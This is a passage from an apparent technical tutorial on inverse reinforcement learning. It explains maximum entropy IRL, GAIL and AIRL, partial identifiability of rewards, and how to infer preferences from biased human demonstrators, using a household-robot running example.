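The designers can also use a posterior to see how sure the learner is. They could have the robot ask for another demonstration when the odds are close, or avoid actions that would be disastrous under any reward that is still plausible. They can also weigh the sensor's readings against the person's choices. Suppose a sensor has a 1 percent chance of a fault that makes it read 1 in a worthless shower. A reading of 1 there favours the shower hypothesis by 100 to 1, but three kitchen choices still outweigh it by about 4 to 1. Further readings from the same sensor add nothing, but a fourth kitchen choice raises the odds to about 30 to 1. Everitt and colleagues' CR agent, which treats observed reward as evidence about true reward, would reason in the same way if it had this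 data.

The odds compare only the candidate rewards on the list, and in practice that list is enormous. Ramachandran and Amir's method explores it by random sampling, and the learner has to solve the MDP again to get Q for each new reward it tries.

### Maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues found a flaw in applying the Boltzmann rule one action at a time. A driver might have three equally good routes across a town, with a first junction that offers a choice between one route and a road that later forks into the other two. The rule gives each option at that junction a probability of one half, so the unforked route gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. The prediction depends on where the roads fork, so a learner that uses it will infer drivers' preferences incorrectly.

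They therefore assign probabilities to whole paths. If f is the total of each feature along a path, the path's probability is

P(path) = exp(w · f) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths. Equally good routes are now equally likely, wherever they fork. No separate β appears because the weights absorb it. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β.

The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over paths match the demonstrator's average feature totals, but most favour some paths for no reason in the data. The distribution with the highest entropy is the most evenly spread one that still matches those totals, and it has this exponential form.

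To find the weights, the learner maximises the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated paths. The slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the demonstrations, is simple:

gradient = demonstrated features − expected features

The first term is the average feature total in the demonstrations. The second is the average total the model predicts with its current weights. If the demonstrator visits the kitchen more often than the model predicts, the learner raises the kitchen's weight and predicts again.

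Suppose the person at the joystick chooses the kitchen three times out of four. With both weights at zero, the model predicts the kitchen half the time, so the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for the kitchen and −0.25 for the shower. The weights move apart until the model also predicts the kitchen three times out of four, which happens when the kitchen's weight exceeds the shower's by log 3, or about 1.1. The features then match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to this method too. If the person had chosen the kitchen every time, no gap would be large enough for a perfect match and the weights would keep growing. In practice, a learner needs a penalty on large weights, or a prior, to prevent this.

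The second term is hard to compute because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing them. It works backwards from the end states, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state, and uses these sums to get the probability of each action. It then works forwards from the start, using these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

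"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. The learner trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest from their start and end points.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90 percent matched |
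|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule for each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gain over the action-by-action rule is small but statistically significant. But the comparison measures how well each model predicts drivers' behaviour, and a model can predict well with a reward that would be unsafe to maximise.

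The original method also assumed that chance has little effect on what people do. In a highly random environment, spreading probability over whole paths mixes a person's choices with her luck, which biases the model towards risk-taking. Ziebart and other colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

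### A classifier in place of a formula

These methods require few enough states to enumerate and a known probability for every transition, so they cannot be used for a robot with many joints or camera input. In 2016 Ho and Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which needs only samples of behaviour. It trains a classifier, called the discriminator or critic, to estimate the probability D that a given state and action came from the demonstrator rather than the agent. The agent then trains to raise D, the discriminator trains on the agent's new behaviour, and these two steps repeat.

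If the demonstrator and the agent supply equal amounts of data, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = demonstrator's share / (demonstrator's share + agent's share)

where each share is the fraction of (discounted) time spent on that state and action. If scrubbing takes up 60 percent of the owner's time and 20 percent of the robot's, D is 0.75 for scrubbing. For standing in the shower, which she never does while cleaning, D is 0. The robot scores higher by scrubbing more and showering less, with no formula for cleanliness and no reward sensor.

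But the score becomes less informative as the robot improves. Once the robot behaves exactly like the owner, D is 0.5 for everything, so the discriminator scores scrubbing no higher than anything else. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the finished discriminator is therefore useless as a reward for training another agent. GAIL produces a policy but not the reward that IRL is supposed to produce.

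Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds a reward into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to the action, and f is a learned score. The agent trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). The −log π(a | s) term accounts for the current policy, so f can still vary across states and actions even when D has settled at 0.5.

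On its own, f still mixes two things. A step down the hall may score well because the hall is pleasant or because the kitchen is at the end of it. Fu and colleagues split the score into

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

so that h can absorb how promising each state is, leaving g as the reward for being there. They prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under strict conditions. The environment must have no randomness and link its states closely enough, the true reward must depend only on the state, the demonstrator must be optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, and training must reach its best possible result.

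### What a reward adds to copying

Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's recorded actions without inferring a reward, but the clone can drift away from her behaviour. Suppose that, in the states she visits, the clone picks a different action from hers with average probability ε per step, and that a bad step loses at most 1 unit of reward. On a task of T steps, the probability that it makes at least one mistake is at most Tε. After its first mistake it may be in a state she never visited, and it could then lose up to 1 on each remaining step. Its expected total loss relative to the demonstrator is therefore at most T × Tε, or εT², a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010.

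With one mistake in 10,000 steps, the bound is 1 for a task of 100 steps and 100 for a task of 1,000. This is the worst case, and a clone loses much less if it can easily get back on course after a mistake or if its demonstrator recorded some recoveries.

A robot with an inferred reward can work out how to recover from a mistake. If it ends up at the bathroom door, where the owner never stopped, it turns round because the kitchen still has a higher inferred reward than the shower. Its training also includes its own mistakes, since it uses its own trajectories to calculate the feature expectations that it tries to match to the demonstrator's. Rearranging Abbeel and Ng's formula shows that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, the upper bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead matter, rather than to its square. In their experiments on a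 128-by-128 grid, the algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer trajectories than a learner that copied her action in each square.

A learned reward can also apply outside the setting in which someone demonstrated the task. Ziebart and colleagues learned one set of weights from taxi trips to many destinations, and could use it for a destination that no driver in the data had visited. Google Maps now uses IRL to choose routes, with a reward model of 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that this improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

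Fu and colleagues tested larger changes. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The policy that GAIL had learned on the original ant failed to move forward and scored −59. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 316. AIRL achieved this only when its reward depended on the state alone. On one benchmark where nothing changed between training and testing, that restriction cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892. Without the restriction, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well on unchanged tasks, so the explicit reward helped only when the body or the maze changed. All the demonstrations in these experiments came from agents trained on the true reward, and such agents are more consistent than people.

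### What the inference costs

Cloning needs only the recordings, but IRL also needs information about what the demonstrator could have achieved by acting differently. This can come from a model of the environment or from trials. In the Pittsburgh study, the model was a map of every road. A household robot has no comparable model of what happens when it pushes a plate, and errors in an estimated model carry over into the inferred reward. GAIL and AIRL replace the model with rollouts, which are fresh runs of the agent's current policy in every round of training. Rollouts are easy to run in a simulator, but in the flat each one means letting a half-trained robot handle crockery it could break.

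Someone must also choose the features, and may leave out something the demonstrator cares about, such as the wet floor that the camera did not record. Abbeel and Ng show that the extra shortfall is at most proportional to the largest gap between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of features. A separate feature for every state would close the gap, but k would then be the number of states and the learner would need many more demonstrations. Neural networks can construct features from raw data, which saves the work of choosing them but makes it harder to know what the reward depends on.

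The features can also be corrupted, because the robot has to compute them with its own sensors while it works. Suppose it has correctly learned from the demonstrations that the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. If its detector for "in the kitchen" short-circuits under water and reads 1, the inferred reward in the shower is 1 again, because the owner's demonstrations can correct the weights but not the measurements they multiply.

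## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Even if the robot's sensors all work, its model of the owner is exactly right, and it has unlimited recordings of her, it can't work out her reward function. Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, fits any optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that a linear-programming solver may return a constant reward because the constraints don't rule one out.

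Partial identifiability means that several reward functions, called the feasible set, explain the same behaviour equally well, however much data there is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what ambiguity remains with several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from people's choices over time.

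### Shaping and redistribution

Suppose the owner steers the robot from the hall with two buttons. The left button sends it to the kitchen, the right button sends it to the shower, and it stays wherever it arrives. She always presses left. This may be because being in the kitchen is good, or because pressing the left button is good. As long as the left button leads to the kitchen, no recording can show which explanation is right.

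Two changes to a reward function turn one explanation into the other. Both are easiest to describe if the reward, written R(s, a, s′), can depend on the state, the action and the next state.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses that potential when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

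For example, a reward function might give 0.6 for each minute in the kitchen, with γ = 0.9. If the kitchen has a potential of 6 and the other rooms have 0, the step from the hall to the kitchen now earns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Each later minute in the kitchen earns 0.6 + 5.4 − 6 = 0, so the reward is now for entering the kitchen instead of being there.

The other change is next-state redistribution. It can alter the reward for individual outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same:

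Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

An outcome with probability zero doesn't affect the average, so its reward can be anything. Pressing left never leads to the shower, so the learner can also assign 5.4 to "pressed left and arrived in the shower". Pressing left then earns a reward of 5.4 wherever the robot ends up.

### What different demonstrators reveal

How much ambiguity remains depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a demonstrator who is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, or who follows the maximum causal entropy model, reveals the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution.

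A demonstrator's mistakes are informative because the frequency of each one indicates how much reward it loses. If the true reward were zero everywhere, a Boltzmann-rational owner would press the buttons equally often, so if she presses the left one more often, the reward can't be zero everywhere.

An optimal demonstrator reveals only which actions are best. If the owner always sends the robot to the kitchen, the learner can't tell whether she ranks the shower above or below the hall. This matters only when the kitchen is closed and the robot has to go to the second-best room. Skalse and Abate show that even the set of optimal policies stays uncertain unless the learner knows that the demonstrator takes *every* optimal action some of the time. That assumption rules out the zero reward, because a zero reward makes every action optimal, and the owner would then sometimes press the right button.

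For the maximum causal entropy model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch wrote out the whole feasible set in 2021. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, restate their result. With the reward averaged over next states, and with β as the rationality parameter, every reward that fits has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + (1/β) log π(a | s)

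Here π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, which the recordings reveal. V assigns each state a number that the learner can choose freely. In a flat with three rooms and two actions in each, the learner must infer six rewards, and this formula leaves three numbers free, one for each room. If the demonstrator is optimal, the recordings supply only inequalities, so all six rewards can vary within limits.

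The ambiguity that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves about the reward is harmless if the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove that every reward in her feasible set then ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A robot that trains on "pressing left is good" therefore goes to the kitchen, as its owner wanted.

### When the environment changes

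Suppose an electrician swaps the wires behind the buttons. A robot rewarded for reaching the kitchen will press the right button, while one rewarded for pressing the left button will press left and end up in the shower, even though both rewards fitted every recording perfectly.

Small changes can have the same effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work in the same way. One reward function gives 3 for a step directly right and 0 for a diagonal step. Another gives −3 for a step directly right and 3 for each rightward diagonal. Leftward steps have the opposite rewards. The average reward for trying to move right is 1 under both functions, so both produce the same behaviour. If the grid dries out and the agent always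 lands where it intends, the reward for moving right is 3 under the first function and −3 under the second.

They prove that this problem arises with any change to the transition probabilities, even in a single state. Some pairs of rewards that fit the original behaviour then rank policies in nearly opposite orders.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose the robot can go from the hall to the kitchen directly or through a pantry, and that the reward for entering the pantry rises by 9 while the reward for going on to the kitchen falls by 10. With γ at 0.9, the detour changes in value by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so a demonstrator with that discount factor behaves as before. For a robot with γ at 0.5, the detour gains 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, which may be enough to send it through the pantry every time. Larger changes in the same proportion would fit the demonstrations equally well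 and make the detour even more attractive to the robot.

These are worst-case results, and they allow very contrived rewards. A learner might reasonably prefer "the kitchen is good" to a reward with large bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that preferring simple rewards could help if the true reward is probably simple. But "press the left button" is also simple, so a designer would need some other reason to reject it.

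### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues proposed such a reason in 2017. They call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics they consider. They prove that a reward can be disentangled from all possible dynamics only if it depends on the state alone, which rules out the button reward but not the kitchen reward.

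The converse needs more conditions. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the learned reward reproduces the optimal policy in the training environment, then the learned reward remains correct under other dynamics, provided that the training environment links its states closely enough. For example, suppose a robot in a two-storey house must change floors every minute during training. A bonus for being upstairs would not affect which policy is optimal, because every policy collects it every other minute. The learned reward could therefore contain such a bonus by mistake, and if the robot could later stay on one floor, the bonus would keep it upstairs. Letting the robot stay put during training would expose the error, and Fu and colleagues give such an option as one way to ensure that the states are linked closely enough.

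In small, randomly generated environments with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. In the test with the disabled ant, AIRL succeeded only with a state-only reward, which is good evidence that restricting the reward in this way helps when the dynamics change.

The restriction also excludes some things people care about. An owner may want her robot to put plates down gently, but a state-only reward can't express this unless the state records how they landed.

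### Places the demonstrator could not go

A state-only reward still has to give a value to states that never came up in the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli point out that, under the maximum causal entropy model, the reward can take any value in a state that the demonstrator never reaches. Since this model gives every available action some probability, these are states the demonstrator had no way of reaching. For example, if engineers record the owner in a showroom kitchen with no bathroom, the recordings fit equally well whether the reward values a shower at 0, 1 or a million.

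This gap is the most serious one for corrupted rewards, because the inferred reward may be wrong exactly where the sensor was wrong. In the joystick example, three kitchen choices outweighed a faulty reading that favoured the shower by 100 to 1. The showroom recordings contain no choice between the two rooms, so they leave those odds unchanged. A learner that combines the recordings with the sensor would still send the robot into the shower.

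Ignoring the sensor doesn't solve the problem, since the learner has to give the shower some reward and will calculate it from features it saw elsewhere. If washing up involves running water and leaves wet surfaces, the learner may give positive weights to both features, and the shower has plenty of both.

Recordings from the flat itself would be much more useful, even if the owner never goes near the shower while she cleans. If she is an optimal demonstrator and passes the open bathroom door on her way to the kitchen, the shower's reward can be no higher than the kitchen's, which is enough to contradict a falsely high reading.

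A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices would eventually reveal the size of the difference too, but this can take a long time. Suppose the kitchen is worth 0.6 a minute, the shower is worth nothing, γ is 0.9 and β is 2. Going to the kitchen is then worth 5.4 more than going to the shower, and the odds in its favour are e^10.8, or about 49,000 to 1. With one trip a day, the owner would choose the shower about once every 134 years. Until then, the demonstrations show only that the difference is large.

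Designers can at least look for such gaps before deploying the robot. For each state, they can calculate the highest and lowest rewards that fit the demonstrations. A wide range, such as 0 to 1 for the shower, would reveal a gap, whereas the broken sensor gives a definite reading of 1.

### Narrowing the set

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator shrinks the feasible set if she spends part of her time on previously unseen actions or in unseen states and her performance is close enough to optimal.

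The proof turns on a reward that pays only for what the learner has already seen. Suppose that earlier demonstrators, all optimal, used 20 combinations of state and action between them, and that all rewards are at least zero and add up to 1. A reward of 0.05 for each of those 20 combinations makes every earlier demonstrator optimal. A newcomer who spends 30 percent of her discounted time on other combinations would earn an average of only 0.035 per step, which is 0.015 short. If the learner knows that her behaviour falls short of optimal by less than 0.015, it can discard this reward. For an optimal newcomer, any new combination at all is enough. (Demonstrators who fall further short need a treatment of their own.)

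Demonstrations under different dynamics also give the learner information. If the owner switches to the right button after the electrician changes the wiring, she never valued the left button itself. She has to know about the new wiring, or her first few presses will mislead the learner.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity. Under the formula for the feasible set, demonstrations in a second environment give another expression for the same reward, with different transition probabilities and action frequencies, and a list V′ in place of V. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action. Three rooms with two actions each give six equations for the six unknown numbers in V and V′. At best, these equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. In the button example, some equations are redundant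 because the robot can't leave the kitchen or the shower, but the equations still determine how much better one of those two rooms is than the other.

A different discount factor also gives new equations. In the pantry example, a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 would behave differently if the detour really had the extra reward, so her choices could reveal whether it did.

A policy with a known reward of zero can remove the ambiguity altogether. Suppose that waiting has a reward of zero in every room. In the kitchen, the owner can scrub or wait, and both leave her where she is, so her preference between them depends only on their immediate rewards. If she scrubs nine times as often as she waits and β is 2, the reward for scrubbing is (log 9)/2 higher than the reward for waiting, and since waiting's reward is zero, scrubbing's is (log 9)/2, or about 1.1.

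The same idea works across a whole environment. Setting r(s, a) to zero for the waiting action gives one equation for each state, and because γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution for V. The formula then gives the reward for every other action. But somebody must specify part of the true reward by hand. If waiting under a running shower wastes water that the owner pays for, the zero is wrong there, and the error carries over into the rewards for other actions.

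Designers can also choose what to demonstrate. Asking the owner to steer the robot to the kitchen a thousand more times would not distinguish between any of the remaining rewards. Swapping the wires once would distinguish a reward for the button from a reward for the kitchen, and opening the bathroom door would show how the shower compares. A learner could search for such situations itself by looking for ones where the best action differs between the remaining rewards. But some situations are too dangerous or expensive to stage, and the learner can search only the situations its model includes, so a model of only the showroom would leave out the bathroom.

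### Acting on many possible rewards

When several rewards still fit the demonstrations, the robot needs a rule for choosing what to do. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by the rule they use. Many, including maximum entropy IRL, pick one reward that fits and train on it. Lazzati and Metelli call this approach overly optimistic because it works well only if the chosen reward is close to the true one.

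Under a more cautious rule, the robot chooses the behaviour whose largest possible loss, across all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, is smallest. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this approach and gives an algorithm, with guarantees, for choosing between two policies.

Suppose the learner knows that the kitchen is worth 0.6 a minute and that the shower is worth between 0 and 1. A robot in the kitchen could lose at most 0.4 a minute by not being in the shower, and a robot in the shower could lose up to 0.6 by not being in the kitchen, so the rule chooses the kitchen. If the kitchen were worth 0.4, these losses would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule would choose the shower. The choice also depends on the assumed range. Without any limits on the rewards, the largest possible loss is infinite for every policy, and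 the rule cannot choose between them.

The remaining option is to minimise the average loss over the feasible set. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the robot only has to average the rewards in the set and train on the result, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid. The average depends on how the rewards are weighted. They show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, a common choice, makes some demonstrator policies more likely than others before the robot has seen any data. Their own weighting removes this bias in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but the bias may return in a new one.

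For an optimal demonstrator who takes one definite action in each state, the centroid is very simple once rescaled:

- 1 for the demonstrated action in a state she visited
- 0 for any other action in a state she visited
- 1/A for every action in a state she did not visit, where A is the number of actions

The value in unvisited states is 1/A because any of the A actions there could have been the best one. A learner can calculate all this from recordings alone. If there are 20 visited states and each appears in at least a tenth of recordings, about 60 sufficiently long recordings are enough to find the exact centroid with 95 percent confidence.

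In the button example, suppose the robot has two actions in every room, which in the kitchen and the shower are scrubbing and resting. The owner presses left in the hall and has the robot scrub in the kitchen. After the electrician swaps the wires, pressing left earns 1 and leads to the shower, which is worth 0.5 a minute. With γ at 0.9, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.5. Pressing right earns nothing at first but leads to the kitchen, where scrubbing earns 1 a minute, for a total of 9, so the robot goes to the kitchen. But with γ at 0.5, the totals are 1.5 for left and 1 for right, so it goes to the shower.

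Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a 10-by-10 grid. The demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped, and the new environment reversed the effect of every move. The resulting policy was mostly directed at repeating the demonstrated actions in the states where the demonstrator had taken them. This is a sensible compromise when nothing favours one explanation over another, but it doesn't reveal what the demonstrator wanted. The method also works only when the states and actions are few enough to list, and the simulations are meant as illustrations. Kim and colleagues use a related idea to select a reward from their feasible sets.

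The centroid does not make the robot especially cautious about unfamiliar places, so a designer would have to add that caution separately. If the left button stops working after the owner makes her recordings, the robot stays in the hall and presses it for ever, because each press still earns 1. If somebody removes the button and the robot must choose between waiting in the hall for 0 a minute and entering the shower for 0.5, it enters the shower.

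## Separating what people want from how they err

The ambiguities described so far remain even when the learner knows exactly how the demonstrator chooses her actions. When it doesn't know, the same behaviour can fit very different rewards. Suppose the owner of the flat leaves the plates in the sink on weekdays and washes them at weekends. She may always prefer clean plates but be too tired to wash them after work, or she may prefer dirty plates from Monday to Friday. Her behaviour fits both explanations equally well, though most people would guess the first. A robot that made the same guess would wash up on weekdays.

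### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by her reward function R and her planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how she decides, including her skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows. The Boltzmann model is one planner, and most IRL methods assume it or something similar. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the learner has to infer the planner too.

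They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let the planner output the person's policy whatever reward it receives. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. Three extreme pairs always fit:

- an indifferent planner, which produces her policy regardless of the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a rational planner, which picks the action with the highest reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for anything else
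- an anti-rational planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else

The rational pair applies the "pressing left is good" explanation to every state. Under this pair, she receives the highest possible reward at every step, so even a perfect planner could not choose better.

For the plates, the reasonable explanation and the three extreme ones lead to four different robots.

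| How the owner chooses | What she wants | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Well, except when tired | Clean plates every day | Wash up every day |
| Always as well as possible | Dirty plates on weekdays, clean ones at weekends | Wash up only at weekends |
| Always as badly as possible | Clean plates on weekdays, dirty ones at weekends | Wash up only on weekdays |
| The same way whatever she wants | Nothing in particular | Anything |

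Observing her in new situations doesn't help when the planner is also unknown, though it narrows the set of rewards when the planner is fixed. If she takes a Tuesday off and washes the dishes, the second explanation still fits once it includes a preference for clean dishes on days off. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows her whole policy and can predict everything she will do. They also point out that the No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues still applies when her behaviour replaces the observed reward.

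### Preferring the simplest explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair that fits does not solve this problem, even though a taste for dirty plates that vanishes every Saturday looks contrived. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

The indifferent pair has a program only slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits the owner's behaviour. It adds two short instructions to that shortest program. The first applies the planner to the reward, which gives her policy. The second outputs a planner that returns this policy whatever its input, together with a reward of zero. Similar instructions produce the rational and anti-rational pairs.

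The reasonable pair also has a mirror image, in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner treats each reward function as if it were its opposite. The two changes cancel out, so both pairs predict the same behaviour. A program that searches for the lowest number takes no more code than one that searches for the highest, so a learner that judges pairs only by program length can't determine whether the tired owner wants clean plates or dirty ones.

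These results depend on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the reasonable pair as the single digit 0 and give every other pair an extremely long encoding. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that wrapping a policy or reversing a sign takes little code, which seems a fair condition.

Their claim that the reasonable pair is *more* complex than the extreme ones has weaker support, and they call it a conjecture. They argue that a full account of a person's errors must be very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as an error, and some change their minds after hearing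 an argument. Choosing one account therefore requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

The conjecture matters because a slightly longer program can be much less probable. A common simplicity prior halves a program's probability with each extra bit, so a pair that needs 20 more bits than another starts out about a million times less likely. If the reasonable pair happened to be the shortest, this prior could make it much more probable than the indifferent pair. But the prior would not reliably make the reasonable pair more probable than its mirror image, and a robot that trained on the mirror image would pursue what the owner wants to avoid.

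Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty on running time would count against the rational pair, whose planner has to compute the person's policy once for every available action, but it would not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, since no reward is simpler than zero. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three extreme pairs, but a learner could then combine them, for instance by treating the person as indifferent in half the states and rational in the rest.

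One reply is that many biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory, so a learner could treat people as optimal within those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that working out the limits seems extremely difficult in practice. They also reject the approach's assumption that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the theorem but look for small assumptions that would avoid its conclusion. They first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so one simple planner has to explain them all. This excludes some contrived planners, but not one that minimises the reversed reward, because in every task that planner behaves exactly like one that maximises the true reward. They therefore add a second assumption, either that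 the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the reward in some of the tasks.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and a learner can't deduce them from observations alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about one another's motives and mistakes.

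An example from poker shows how much assumptions about a person's reasoning matter when inferring what they want. Alice has a full house, and the only hand that beats it is four tens. Bob is unlikely to hold that hand, but he has been betting as though he does. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence. Neither explanation is absurd, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

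Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that examining the steps of Alice's reasoning could show which explanation is right, since she calculates from the cards in one and from Bob's manner in the other. That would require knowing which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. We could also watch her play when she knows what cards Bob holds, but interpreting her choices would again rely on normative assumptions.

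### Building known biases into the model

Designers can supply the assumptions by writing particular biases into the human model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for time inconsistency, in which a person makes a plan and later abandons it. The learner uses Bayesian inference over hypotheses that each specify the person's reward function, what she believes, how heavily she discounts the future, whether she foresees her own lapses and how noisy her choices are.

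Hyperbolic discounting models time inconsistency by dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But she values $110 in 31 days at $3.44 and $100 in 30 days at $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, she takes the $100. Discounting by a constant factor γ never causes such a reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each extra day.

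In one of their examples, a woman sets out for a vegetarian cafe but stops at a doughnut shop, even though an identical shop was closer to her starting point. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the closer shop, and if she had wanted the cafe, she would have kept walking. A model that assumes good choices with random errors can explain her behaviour only as a lot of noise.

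Hyperbolic discounting explains it better. Suppose k is 1, each step takes a minute, a doughnut is worth 6 and the cafe is worth 10. The doughnut shops are 8 and 9 minutes away, and the cafe is 11. At the start, the cafe's discounted value is 10/12, or 0.83, and the closer doughnut's is 6/9, or 0.67, so Alice heads for the cafe. When she is a minute from the second doughnut shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 6/2 = 3 and the cafe's is 10/4 = 2.5, so she stops for a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee this change of mind. A sophisticated person with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

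If the learner infers that Alice is naive, it can also infer that she values the cafe more than a doughnut, but not by enough to make her walk past the doughnut shop. False beliefs add further possible explanations. Somebody who takes the longer route may be avoiding the doughnuts, or may be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed.

Evans and colleagues compared their learner with human judges. In one test, a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, taking the long route to the cafe. The learner put the probability that this person preferred the cafe at 59 percent, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error of 7 points includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that people lean towards the cafe, but it does suggest that they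 weren't just counting choices. In another test, participants wrote their own explanations of a single walk, and the three most common kinds were also the three that the learner rated highest.

Agreement with human judges shows that the learner's normative assumptions match people's, but those assumptions could still be wrong. The conclusion that the person preferred the cafe assumes that the undiscounted reward is what she really wants. Someone who thinks immediate pleasures should count for more could reasonably say that she wanted the doughnut. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

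The method also covers only the biases its designers include, and choosing the wrong one can lead to harmful mistakes. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

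### Learning the bias from tasks with a known reward

If the learner is given a person's goals in some tasks, it can compare her behaviour there with the best behaviour and use the difference to interpret her behaviour in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty.

They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator. Six chose without random error:

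- an optimal planner
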